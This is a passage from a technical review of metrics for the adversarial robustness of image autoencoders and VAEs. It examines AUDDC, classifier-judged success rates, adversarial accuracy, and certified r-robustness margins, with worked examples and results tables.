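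Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues don't explain why 16-step DRAW resists latent attacks so much better than output attacks. One possibility is that the latent attack has a stricter goal than necessary. It tries to match the target's codes at all 16 steps, and each code depends on what the model has drawn so far. Many different sequences of strokes could produce nearly the same picture, and an output attack can use any of them.

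AUDDC can't show whether output attacks only blur, because blurring alone can improve an attack's score. Suppose that, at a distortion of 0.1, an attack turns the output into the plain grey image from the four-pixel example, with its vertical value of 0.4, and gets no closer to the target at higher distortions. Its curve runs through (0, 1), (0.1, 0.4) and (1, 0.4), so its area is 0.07 + 0.36 = 0.43. Someone looking at the output would say the attack had failed to produce the target, as Tabacof and colleagues did in 2016. But AUDDC would rate it as more successful than the average output attack on 16-step DRAW with attention, because 0.43 is lower than that average of 0.47.

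Output attacks are especially likely to benefit from blurring, because they minimise pixel distance directly and blurring is often an easy way to reduce it. Some of DRAW's fall from 95 to 47 could therefore be due to blur. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues' description of the images is compatible with this. They report that attacks on 16-step DRAW with attention failed to reach the target, distorted the input heavily, or both.

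### Agreement with visual judgement

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues report that AUDDC correlates well with a qualitative assessment of the attacks. This correlation would be some evidence against the objection that L2 distance is a poor guide to what people see.

The researchers made the visual assessment themselves. They picked five of the 20 image pairs at random for each dataset and looked at the results for four models: the plain VAE, the convolutional VAE, and 16-step DRAW with and without attention. From the 51 attacks on each pair, they chose the one closest to the average input distortion. They showed latent attacks for the two simpler VAEs and output attacks for DRAW, because those were the more successful type of attack against each model.

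They then compared the original's reconstruction, the altered input, the output under attack and the target's reconstruction. In a perfect attack, the altered input would look the same as the original, and the output would look like the target's reconstruction. The images supported the broad conclusion that 16-step DRAW with attention resisted the attacks best.

They did not measure how well AUDDC agrees with visual impressions. They recorded no visual ratings to correlate with the scores and brought in no outside judges. They describe their standard as their own "subjective perception of resistance to attacks". They had tried other measures, including the slope of a line fitted to the plot, and preferred AUDDC because it matched this perception better. Their impressions therefore helped them choose the measure and then served as evidence for it. A stronger test would be to show the images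 to people who don't know the scores, ask them which model resisted better, and count how often their answers agree with AUDDC.

The visual comparison also uses only one distortion level per pair, while AUDDC combines the whole range. That level is an average for each curve, so the inputs for two models may not be equally distorted. The comparison is reasonable evidence that AUDDC can detect a large difference between models, but it can't confirm a difference of a few points.

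### No attack was both convincing and invisible

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues found by visual inspection that no attack produced a good reconstruction of the target without immediately visible changes to the input.

Every attack that Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle inspected would have failed a strict test that required the output to look convincingly like the target and the input to look unaltered. The models' AUDDC scores still range from 9 to 97, because AUDDC measures how the attacks trade one goal against the other. It can therefore rank models even when no attack achieves both, which is useful for comparing designs. But a low score doesn't mean that anyone could carry out the kitten attack from the start of this report against the model.

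The result also depends on how closely the altered input must match the original. In the kitten scenario, the sender has no clean copy for comparison and may accept a grainy picture as long as it still shows a kitten, so an attack with visible distortion could work. Neither axis of the plot measures whether the input still looks like a kitten.

### What the average hides

*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) argues for averaging over distortion levels when the model is a classifier. It notes that researchers often compare defences at a single size of change, frequently the one they used in training, although a real attacker could use many sizes. Even when a change is visible, a person may still recognise the object, so a good classifier should still get it right.

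This reasoning applies only partly to autoencoders, which are meant to reproduce their input, including any visible changes. At the right-hand edge of the plot, the input can be the target itself, so the correct output is also the target. An output that approaches the target at a distortion of 0.9 may be a faithful reconstruction of an input that already looks like the target, but it lowers the score just as a real failure would.

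A score of 0.5 can describe a model that behaves exactly as it should, as Sun and colleagues' results illustrate. With their defence, the altered MNIST digits that fooled the plain VAE always looked like the target. The defended model scored 0.55 under latent attacks and 0.45 under output attacks, close to the 0.5 of a perfect copier.

Averaging is most misleading for someone who cares only about invisible changes. If people start to notice the distortion at 0.1 on the horizontal axis, only the first tenth of the plot's width matters to that person, but the other nine tenths can outweigh it. At a distortion of 0.1, a model facing the blurring attack described above returns a featureless grey image, while a model facing the sudden attack still returns its normal reconstruction. The AUDDC is 0.43 for the first model and 0.26 for the second, so it ranks the model that has already failed as more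 resistant.

Curves from real models can also cross. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, adapted AUDDC to attacks that alter the latent code directly, as someone interfering with a transmission might. They plotted the output's similarity to the clean reconstruction against the size of the change to the code, using two measures: structural similarity (SSIM) and LPIPS, a distance based on the internal features of a trained neural network.

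They then trained a VAE to withstand small changes to its codes. By SSIM, it did better than an ordinary VAE under weak attacks and worse under strong ones. They attribute this reversal to the training, which used only weak attacks. A single area under the curve would hide the reversal, and which model scored better would depend on the strongest attack the evaluator included.

Lu and Chen's version also requires an arbitrary boundary, because SSIM and LPIPS have no counterpart to the limits that Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues took from the images. Lu and Chen set the boundaries by hand, at 0.4 for SSIM and 0.15 for LPIPS in their main comparisons and at other values in a later one. As long as no curve crosses the boundary, moving it changes every model's area by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But the percentage difference between two areas changes, so a claim that one model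 is 20% more resistant than another depends on where the boundary was set.

The choice of similarity measure can change the ranking too. Among three VAEs trained on CelebA, the standard one had the best area by LPIPS (0.134) and the worst by SSIM (0.433), although the three SSIM areas differed by only 0.005.

*Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023), a systematic review, lists AUDDC as one of several measures researchers use to assess attacks on autoencoders. Willetts and colleagues kept the wide range of C values but reported two other quantities: the value of the attacker's objective at the end of the search, and how improbable the target image was under the model given the attacked code. These two quantities have no common scale. In their most heavily regularised models, the attacker's final objective under latent attacks rose by a factor of about ten million, while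 the measure of improbability only doubled. AUDDC scores, by contrast, share one scale with a known meaning at each end.

The simplest fix is to stop measuring at the largest distortion that matters. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* does this for classifiers, measuring the area under the accuracy curve only up to a chosen maximum distortion. For an autoencoder, dividing this partial area by the width of the range would give the average remaining distance to the target within that range. With a maximum of 0.1, the gradual attack would score 0.9, the sudden attack 1 and the blurring attack 0.7, which is the right order for someone worried about invisible changes. But the evaluator has to decide how much distortion is too much, which is half of the decision AUDDC was meant to avoid.

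## Kos, Fischer and Song (2017): using a classifier to judge the output

The year before AUDDC appeared, Kos and colleagues proposed bringing back the yes-or-no outcome by judging the class of the output image.

### The oracle and its stand-in

Write G(x) for the whole model's output, dec(enc(x)), and t for the label the attacker wants. A targeted attack then solves this problem:

minimise ‖x* − x‖ subject to ORACLE(G(x*)) = t

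The formula is almost the same as the one for attacking a classifier, except that the label applies to the reconstruction. ORACLE stands for a judge that reliably distinguishes images of class t from all others. The definition assumes that the images fall into meaningful classes, even if the training data is unlabelled, and that the unattacked model normally returns an image of the same class as its input.

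Since no perfect oracle is available, Kos and colleagues trained a classifier as a substitute. They froze the weights of the trained autoencoder, ran labelled images through the encoder, and trained a small network with two hidden layers to predict each image's label from its latent code rather than its pixels. On MNIST, this classifier labelled 98.05% of the validation digits correctly.

### The feedback loop and two success rates

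The obvious way to use this classifier is to encode the altered image and see which label comes out. But that label describes the code, while the receiver sees the decoded picture. Kos and colleagues therefore pass the image through the model and then encode the result, which they call a reconstruction feedback loop:

1. The encoder and decoder turn the altered image x* into the output G(x*).
2. The encoder turns this output into a second code.
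3. The classifier predicts a label ŷ from the second code.

They report that the loop improved the classifier's accuracy on attacked images by 60% on average.

They then compute two success rates over N attacked images, where y is the true label of the original:

success ignoring the target = (number of images with ŷ ≠ y) / N

success including the target = (number of images with ŷ = t) / N

Kos, Fischer and Song leave out originals that already belong to the target class. Every image that reaches the target class therefore also counts towards the first rate, so the second rate can't be higher than the first.

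In the following ten invented cases, the attacker wants a 0.

| Original | Output as a person sees it | Label ŷ | Wrong label | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Blurred 3 | 3 | No | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | No | No |
| 8 | Smear | 3 | Yes | No |
| 9 | Smear | 0 | Yes | Yes |
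| 9 | 4 | 4 | Yes | No |

The success rate is 80% if any wrong label counts and 50% if the label must match the target. A person would count only four zeros. The classifier has no "not a digit" option, so it labels the smears too, and it happens to give one of them the target label.

### Three attacks on a VAE-GAN

Kos and colleagues report results mainly for a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained together with a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish real images from the decoder's. The decoder learns from the discriminator's output instead of a pixel-by-pixel error, and its reconstructions are noticeably better than a plain VAE's.

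Besides the latent and output attacks, Kos, Fischer and Song tried a classifier attack, which alters the image until the classifier assigns the image's first code to the target class, without running the decoder. The table below lists the average L2 distortion of the input, the time needed to make 1,000 altered images, and the two success rates. The success rates are averages over all 90 pairs of original and target digits, with one image or its code as the target for the latent attack.

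| Dataset and attack | Distortion | Seconds | Ignoring target | Including target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 52% | 22% |
| MNIST, output | 3.68 | 734 | 95% | 84% |
| MNIST, latent | 2.96 | 236 | 96% | 76% |
| SVHN, classifier | 1.77 | 274 | No effective setting found | No effective setting found |
| SVHN, output | 2.36 | 895 | 27% | 3% |
| SVHN, latent | 2.80 | 242 | 82% | 51% |

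The output attack is slowest because it has to compute a full reconstruction at every step.

The output attack's MNIST rates need some caution because Kos and colleagues also report a second set for it that matches the latent attack's results to two decimal places for all 90 pairs. They regard this as expected because both attacks had the same target images. But two different objectives would hardly produce identical results for every pair, so a copying error seems more likely.

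On SVHN, the latent attack changed the inputs more than the output attack did, so the comparison isn't quite fair, although the gap of 51% to 3% is probably too large for that to explain. The output attack's 27% may not reflect the attack at all, because the loop may misclassify that many house numbers without one. When the original was a 0, the loop returned a wrong label for 29% to 34% of images, whichever of the nine other digits was the target. The rates for the other starting digits also vary little between targets. Neither attack's success rate excludes errors the loop would make without an attack.

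### Fooling the classifier without changing the picture

The classifier attack on MNIST succeeded far more often when judged by the first code than after the feedback loop. On the first code, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% for nine of the ten target digits and to 1.98% for the tenth, and nearly all the wrong labels were the target digit. After the feedback loop, only 22% of the outputs counted as the target. When the target was 4, the rate was 0% for every starting digit. Most of those outputs looked like 5s, and those that had started as 5s looked like 0s or 3s.

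Kos and colleagues explain that the classifier sometimes assigns wrong labels with high confidence to codes far from those of the training images, and that the decoder can't turn such codes into plausible pictures. The attack needs only a code that the classifier labels as a 4, and many of those codes don't decode to an image of a 4.

A large change in the code is not enough either. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) examines encoders that turn an image into a list of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. For one family of encoders, which used 128 tokens per image, even attacks that failed to mislead the larger model using the tokens changed the large majority of them.

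The feedback loop catches many of these false successes, but it can also reject an attack that worked as intended. With 8 as the target on MNIST, the latent attack scored 0% for every starting digit. When any change of digit counted as a success, it scored 100% for every starting digit except 0, for which it scored 0%. These scores are what would result if the loop labelled every output as a 0. The attack aimed at the code of one randomly chosen 8, and the model probably rebuilt that 8 as an image the classifier labelled as a 0. The attack may therefore have reproduced its target well and still scored 0%. When Kos and colleagues aimed at the average code of all the training 8s, the success rate ranged from 12% to 100%, depending on the starting digit.

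On SVHN, the loop gave lower success rates than the researchers had counted by eye. With 0 as the target, the latent attack's success rate averaged 61% with the loop, compared with roughly 85% by eye. The output attack's rate was 2% with the loop and about 5% by eye. The two methods may not have covered exactly the same images, but the latent attack did far better under both.

### When the input changes class too

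Neither success rate includes a check on the altered input. Kos and colleagues say that a person must still recognise this input as a member of its original class, but their formula requires only that its distance from the original input be small.

They examined 12 altered house numbers with 0 as the target. Eleven of the outputs were zeros. But two of the altered inputs also looked like zeros, and two more could be read as either digit, depending on whether the viewer focused on the light or the dark areas. If the input already looks like a 0, an output of 0 is a faithful reconstruction. Excluding those four images leaves only seven or eight clear successes.

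A stricter definition would add the condition ORACLE(x*) = y, so the input must keep its class while the output changes. Checking this would require human viewers or a classifier that the attack can't easily fool. The encoder under attack is unsuitable because the attack works by making it encode the input incorrectly.

### Labels, appearance and a shared encoder

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues objected that the method is indirect, works only for labelled data, and tests whether the output belongs to the target's class instead of whether it looks like the target.

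The method needs labels, so it could not be used on the CelebA faces. CelebA does label 40 attributes, such as glasses or a moustache, but Kos and colleagues ignored those labels. An attribute classifier could detect that a moustache had appeared, but not that the face had become the target person's. Some image-editing researchers now use language models as judges, which don't need a fixed list of classes.

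The objection about appearance is weaker when the attacker cares only about meaning, though it still applies to the handwriting forger. In the kitten scenario, any legible payment request would work, whatever its typeface or layout. A measure based on pixel distance would score the attack lower for differences that don't matter to the attacker or the victim.

Even if an attacker cares only about changing the meaning, the classifier's classes have to distinguish the original meaning from the changed one. A classifier that only tells contracts from other documents would miss a changed sum of money in a contract.

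Another weakness is that the feedback loop runs through the encoder under attack. If that encoder is too sensitive to small flaws in the decoder's output, the label may reflect those flaws rather than what the picture shows. The loop also makes models hard to compare, because each model's classifier is trained on that model's own codes, so a difference in scores may come from the classifiers. A separate classifier trained on pixels would avoid both problems.

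*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) compares the two approaches on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and close-up images of skin. It tests four tokenizers, once with a classifier that receives the decoded image and once with a classifier that receives the encoded features directly. An attack can ruin one classifier's results and leave the other's intact, so results from the encoded features can't replace results from the decoded image.

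### Adversarial accuracy

Some later researchers dropped the reconstruction from the test altogether. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, wanted codes that other programs could use safely, so they measured how easily an attack on the input could change the answers of a classifier that uses those codes. The resulting measure is called adversarial accuracy. The evaluator computes it in three steps:

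1. Train the encoder and decoder without labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its mean codes, using ordinary images.
3. For each test image, search for a change of at most ε per pixel that makes the classifier's answer wrong.

Adversarial accuracy is the percentage of test images for which the search finds no such change. The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly alters the image in the direction that increases the classifier's error. After each step, PGD brings the image back within the limit ε.

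This gives a definite yes or no for each image, with the border set by the classifier, but the evaluator still chooses ε and the task. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, show how much both choices matter. They used a version of MNIST with coloured digits and trained one classifier to name the digit and another to name the colour. The smooth encoder in the table is the method from the earlier paper, which looks for small input changes that move the code a long way and trains the encoder to reduce that movement. The autoencoding VAE (AVAE) trains the encoder to recover the right code from images the decoder generates. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

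| Model | Digit, no attack | Digit, ε = 0.1 | Digit, ε = 0.2 | Colour, ε = 0.1 | Colour, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 2.0% |
| Smooth encoder, trained at ε = 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 100.0% | 21.8% |
| AVAE | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 99.8% | 87.7% |

The smooth encoder is slightly ahead of the AVAE at 0.1 but far behind at 0.2. Like AUDDC, the score also depends on attack strength. In the smooth-encoder experiments, Cemgil and colleagues used 100 PGD steps with 10 restarts, and found that weaker attacks, such as 50 steps without restarts, typically gave much higher adversarial accuracy.

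They also used 17 of the CelebA attributes that Kos, Fischer and Song had ignored, treating each as a separate yes-or-no task. At ε = 0.1, the plain VAE scored 0.0% on all 17. The smooth encoder scored 86.5% for baldness, 33.0% for glasses and 0.6% for lipstick, so a single robustness figure for the model would mean little.

Some of the high scores may arise because the attribute is rare. A classifier that nearly always predicts "no" for a rare attribute will be right most of the time and will be hard to push to "yes". For straight hair, the smooth encoder's classifier scored 78.7% without an attack and 77.3% under attack. The scores would be similar if about a fifth of the faces had straight hair and the classifier hardly ever detected it.

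Another of their examples has the same problem as the altered house numbers. An attack on the smooth encoder's moustache classifier succeeded by visibly drawing a beard on the face, and the model reconstructed a person with a beard and moustache. Under adversarial accuracy, this counts as a failure of the model, although a person looking at the altered image might give the same answer as the classifier.

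Adversarial accuracy doesn't reliably measure damage to reconstructions because it depends only on the first code. The MNIST experiments had shown that an attack can fool a classifier on that code without producing the target digit, which is the problem the feedback loop was meant to correct. Adversarial accuracy also doesn't measure harm to the decoder. The AVAE raised adversarial accuracy for digits at ε = 0.1 from 5.8% to 88.1%, but its image quality was slightly worse than the plain VAE's. Cemgil and colleagues were mainly interested in the encoder, so the measure suits their purpose better than it suits the sender and receiver.

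*Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) reported both adversarial accuracy and a comparison of the reconstructions. Its defence moves the attacked code in random steps towards codes that better explain the input. On the coloured digits at ε = 0.1, the defence raised the similarity between the attacked and clean reconstructions from 0.36 to 0.96, where 1 means identical. Adversarial accuracy for digits rose only from 4% to 16%, so the defence looked much less effective by this measure than by similarity.

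The two measures came from different attacks, one on the encoder and one on the classifier, so they don't show how the same altered image would score on both. Even without an attack, the defence reduced digit accuracy from 100% to 42%, which limits how high the accuracy under attack could be. The classifier had learned from ordinary mean codes, and the random steps may have moved the codes away from those it could recognise.

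### Classifying the reconstruction of a radio signal

A separate classifier that receives only the reconstruction avoids the problem of the shared encoder. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, used one for radio signals. Their classifier identifies which of six methods a transmitter used to encode bits in a radio wave. They altered the signals to mislead this classifier, passed them through an autoencoder, and measured how often the classifier labelled the reconstructions correctly.

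They compared a VAE with a VQ-VAE, which replaces each part of the code with the nearest entry in a learned list. At ε = 0.1, the classifier's accuracy with the VAE was 84% under a one-step attack and 54% under PGD. With the VQ-VAE, accuracy stayed above 95% under both attacks for small to medium changes. Without either autoencoder, PGD reduced accuracy to about 33%.

These percentages measure how well the autoencoders remove changes designed to fool another model, not how well they resist attack themselves. The attacker used the classifier's error to calculate the changes and ignored the autoencoder, which filtered the altered signal before it reached the classifier. The VQ-VAE was better at removing these changes. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could include it in the optimisation and look for changes that survive reconstruction, and the accuracy might then be much lower.

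The filter also reverses what counts as a good reconstruction. An autoencoder that copied its input perfectly would pass the attacker's changes straight to the classifier and get the worst classification accuracy. One that discarded almost everything except the type of signal could get close to 100%, even if the receiver could no longer recover the bits that the signal carried.

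## Camuto and colleagues (2021): setting a radius of acceptable change

An evaluator can use a classifier to judge a reconstruction only if the images fall into classes. Camuto and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer without labels. The evaluator fixes a distance r in advance, and an attack fails if the reconstruction of the attacked input is more likely than not to stay within r of the reconstruction of the clean input.

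### The test

Write f(x) for the VAE's output, which varies because the code is random, and d for the change to the input. The model is r-robust to d at the image x if:

P( ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ r ) > P( ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ > r )

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the first has to exceed 0.5. Suppose r is 4 and the evaluator draws 100 reconstructions of an altered image. The attack has failed if 70 of them lie within 4 of the clean reconstruction, and succeeded if only 40 do. An evaluator who needs more certainty can require a higher probability, m, instead of 0.5.

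A VAE can also reconstruct the unaltered image in many ways, so the test needs a fixed centre. Camuto and colleagues use g(μ(x)), the image that the decoder g produces from the mean code μ(x), without sampling.

### Encoder noise has to pass first

Sampling alone moves the output away from this centre, by an amount that depends on the encoder's standard deviation σ(x) and the random noise ε:

Δ(x) = g(μ(x) + σ(x)ε) − g(μ(x))

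Camuto and colleagues require that P(‖Δ(x)‖ ≤ r) exceed 0.5 before they consider any attack. If a VAE does not meet this condition, most of its ordinary reconstructions already lie outside the radius, so finding them there during an attack does not show that the attack worked.

The noise therefore sets a minimum for r. An evaluator can estimate this minimum by sampling many reconstructions of the unaltered image and taking their median distance from the centre. On MNIST, the minimum rose as the encoder became noisier.

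Camuto and colleagues also derive a formula, r > √(2T), where T is roughly the total variance of the reconstruction's pixels. They present it as a necessary condition, but their proof, which uses Markov's inequality, shows only that it is sufficient. For a single pixel with a standard deviation of 1, half the outputs lie within 0.67 of the centre, while the formula requires r to exceed 1.41.

### The margin and its lower bound

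The margin R is the largest input distortion for which the test holds, so that the model passes under every smaller change, whatever its direction. Averaging R over many images gives a score for the whole model. Theorem 1 gives a lower limit for a single image:

R ≥ σ_min × Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖ + higher-order terms

- σ_min is the smallest of the encoder's standard deviations, one for each number in the code.
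- p is P(‖Δ(x)‖ ≤ r), the probability of passing without an attack. The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts it to a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.98 about 2.
- J is the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the mean code changes with each pixel. Its size ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

If σ_min is 0.5, p is 0.84 and ‖J‖ is 2.5, the margin is at least about 0.5 × 1.0 / 2.5 = 0.2, ignoring higher-order terms.

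The proof treats the possible codes for an image as a cloud around the mean code. In the example, 84% of the cloud decodes to acceptable pictures. An attack shifts the cloud. The proof assumes the worst case, in which all the bad codes lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction where the cloud is narrowest. This boundary is one standard deviation, or 0.5, from the centre, so a shift of 0.5 puts half the cloud beyond it. Changing the input moves the mean code by at most about 2.5 times the length of the change, so the attacker needs a change of at least 0.2 to shift the cloud that far.

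Camuto and colleagues adapted this argument from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which adds Gaussian noise to a classifier's input and takes the most frequent label. They did not need to add noise, because a VAE's latent code is already noisy.

The bound includes higher-order terms because the proof treats the encoder as linear near x. For networks made of linear pieces, the bound is exact if a change of that size stays within one piece. This condition can fail in practice, since Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces in the classifiers they examined. The proof also assumes that the attack changes the mean code but not σ(x). To check this, Camuto and colleagues attacked 25 images per VAE and found that most of the damage came through the mean.

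Noise also lowers p, so a noisier encoder may not be safer, even though the formula seems to imply that it is. For example, an invented model could have a single number as its code, an encoder and decoder that both preserve distances exactly, and r = 1.

| Encoder noise σ | Probability of passing without an attack | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
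| 1.5 | 0.495 | None |

Noise only does harm in this model, but it helps when the bad codes lie in small, scattered pockets, because an attacker can steer a fixed code into a pocket while random codes will mostly miss it. Noise during training can also improve the decoder. Willetts and colleagues argue that it forces neighbouring codes to represent similar images.

### The maximum-damage attack

To measure margins in practice, Camuto and colleagues introduced an untargeted attack called maximum damage. Like Ramanaik and colleagues' untargeted attack, it maximizes output distortion within a perturbation budget, but it also includes the encoder's random noise in the attacked code. Camuto and colleagues describe the objective as distance from the original image, but their formula uses distance from the clean reconstruction.

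To estimate a margin, Camuto and colleagues start with a budget of 10 and run the attack from several random starting points. If the reconstructions fail the test, the researchers lower the budget and repeat the attack until the model passes. A weak optimiser makes this estimate too high, just as it raises AUDDC. The theorem underestimates the margin, so the true value should lie between the two figures, as far as the linear approximation holds.

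The maximum-damage attack doesn't always find the most damaging change. Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, attacked a standard VAE trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the maximum-damage attack produced a mean squared error of 0.0188, while an attack on the latent code produced 0.0216.

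Researchers also use the name "maximum damage" for different attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) uses it for an attack that moves the latent code as far as possible under a per-pixel limit, so "maximum damage" scores from different papers may not be comparable.

### Do larger margins mean less damage?

Camuto and colleagues compared margins with damage using five separately trained networks and 25 images. They measured damage as the relative drop in the log-likelihood of the original image when the attacked code replaces the ordinary one. Larger margins went with smaller drops. The theoretical bound also rose almost in proportion to the estimated margin.

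This supports using the margin as a measure of robustness, but the evidence is partly circular. Maximum-damage attacks produced both the estimated margins and the damage, so an image on which the attack works badly will look robust by both measures.

They then trained MNIST models with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to the encoder's standard deviation. With r = 4, the margin grew with the constant. When attacked, the noisier models also assigned a higher likelihood to the original image.

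Camuto and colleagues got a similar effect with the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term in the training objective by β. They compared values of 0.1, 1 and 10, where β = 1 gives an ordinary VAE. As β rose, the encoder became noisier and its Jacobian smaller. Both changes raise the bound in Theorem 1 if p stays high enough. The estimated margins also rose across the MNIST dataset.

Willetts and colleagues tested two related models. The β-TCVAE penalises statistical dependence between the numbers in the code, and the Seatbelt-VAE applies this penalty to a model with several layers of codes. The researchers ran latent attacks aimed at images with a different label, then gave the reconstructions to a convolutional classifier. The table shows the classifier's accuracy before and after the attack.

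| Model | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 67% → 13% | 44% → 7% |
| β-TCVAE | 64% → 36% | 42% → 32% |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 67% → 41% | 41% → 34% |

These figures measure changes of class, so they don't show whether the models would pass the radius test. In one of Willetts and colleagues' examples on CelebA, an attack on a β-TCVAE failed to produce the target person's face, but the output was also a poor reconstruction of the original person. A score based on distance to the target would count this attack as a failure, but the radius test could count it as a success, because it measures how far the output has moved from the clean reconstruction in any direction.

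Encoder noise may help only against attacks on the input. When Lu and Chen altered the latent codes directly, plain autoencoders resisted better than VAEs, although the gap tended to shrink as the codes got longer.

### Guarantees for every attack

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size can break the test, so it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. The bound in Theorem 1 is an approximate certificate, and an evaluator can compute it only after training.

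In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto, Willetts and Rainforth build the guarantee into the model by limiting its Lipschitz constants. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 5, inputs 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.5 apart. The layers' constants multiply, so a three-layer network's constant stays within 5 if each layer's constant stays within about 1.71.

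Barrett and colleagues compare two random reconstructions, one with the attack and one without, and require them to lie within r of each other with probability greater than m. Let a be the decoder's Lipschitz constant, b that of the encoder's mean, and ‖σ‖ the size of the encoder's noise, which they keep the same for all images. The margin for every possible input is then at least:

R ≥ √( (1 − m)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖² ) / b

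They also derive a second bound and use whichever is larger. In the cases below, the first is larger.

In their MNIST experiments, Camuto and colleagues set r to 8 and m to 0.5. With ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and both constants at 5, the guaranteed margin is √(0.5 × 1.6² − 0.04) / 5, or about 0.22. With both constants at 10, it is about 0.05. A distortion of 0.22 spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels changes each by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, Barrett and colleagues illustrate their method with attacks of size up to 3.

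The margins Camuto and colleagues estimated with attacks were always larger than the guaranteed ones, as they should be, but often much larger. They accept this looseness in exchange for a guarantee made before training. Against the same attacks, the constrained models had larger margins on average than a standard VAE.

The Lipschitz constraint makes reconstructions worse. Barrett and colleagues found that useful Lipschitz constants ran from about 5 to 10. Below 5 the reconstructions were too poor, and above 10 the models were about as easy to attack as a standard VAE. Within that range, models with larger margins gave the original images lower likelihood. The codes also spread far beyond the reference distribution, which makes it harder to generate new images. Giving the KL term more weight reduced the spread.

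Xu and colleagues avoid Lipschitz limits with a training method called CIVET. For all inputs within a set distance of a training image, it calculates the range of means and standard deviations that the encoder can produce. It then finds a box of codes that contains at least a chosen share of the samples for each of those inputs, calculates an upper limit on the decoder's error anywhere in the box, and trains the model to reduce that limit.

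The table gives their mean squared errors on MNIST for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The certified limit holds with 95% probability over the model's random sampling.

| Model | No attack | Maximum-damage attack | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, standard training | 0.0023 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| Convolutional, trained on attacks | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| Convolutional, CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
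| Fully connected, Lipschitz limits | 0.0049 | 0.0211 | 0.0253 |
| Fully connected, CIVET | 0.0038 | 0.0197 | 0.0230 |

The second and third models look similar under attack, but their certified limits differ by a factor of seven. A stronger attack could still do much more damage to the second model, but only a little more to the third. At 0.3 per pixel, however, the Lipschitz model had a slightly lower certified limit than CIVET (0.0486 against 0.0507). CIVET also took much longer to train on CIFAR-10, at 296 minutes compared with 45 for standard training and 73 for the Lipschitz model.

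### Nothing in the theory chooses r

All the proofs about r-robustness use a value of r chosen beforehand. Camuto and colleagues used 4 for some of their MNIST experiments, and Barrett and colleagues used 8. For black-and-white digits, switching 16 pixels from black to white gives a distance of 4, and switching 64 gives a distance of 8.

Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, an L2 distance of at most 4.5. If an attack changed a reconstruction in the same way, the model would still pass at r = 8. A certificate at that radius therefore doesn't guarantee that the digit stays the same.

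A smaller r doesn't fully solve the problem, because changes of the same distance can look very different. Switching sixteen pixels could add a stroke, while changing all 784 pixels by 0.14, which also gives a distance of about 4, might only make the background slightly grey. An r small enough to rule out the extra stroke would also reject the harmless grey.

The required probability, m, is also a choice. At m = 0.5, a model can pass even if 49% of its reconstructions under attack fall outside the radius. An attacker with three independent attempts against such a model would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

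Certificates for models that output a single number also depend on a chosen tolerance. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) looks for the largest input change that keeps the output within an acceptable distance of its clean value. A user may know how large an error in a temperature or a price is tolerable, but is unlikely to know what L2 distance between pictures is.

### A decoder that ignores its input

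A decoder that returns the same grey square for every code would be perfectly robust by this definition, although it would be useless as an autoencoder. Its output under attack is identical to its clean reconstruction, so it passes the test for every r and every input change.

Strong regularisation can push a real model in this direction. Camuto and colleagues show that, as β grows, the best encoder for a β-VAE approaches the fixed reference distribution, whose codes contain no information about the image. They warn that such a model will fail the noise test because its reconstructions vary too much, which happens if the decoder still responds to the code. But when the codes are uninformative, a decoder trained to minimise squared error does best by always returning the average training image, so the model passes the test.

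Robustness scores should therefore be reported with a measure of fidelity, such as the distance between the clean reconstruction and the original. A relative measure of damage is not enough, because the grey square's likelihood doesn't fall under attack. A constant decoder would be easy to spot in Xu and colleagues' table, because its error would be high even without an attack.

### Scanning r or changing the distance

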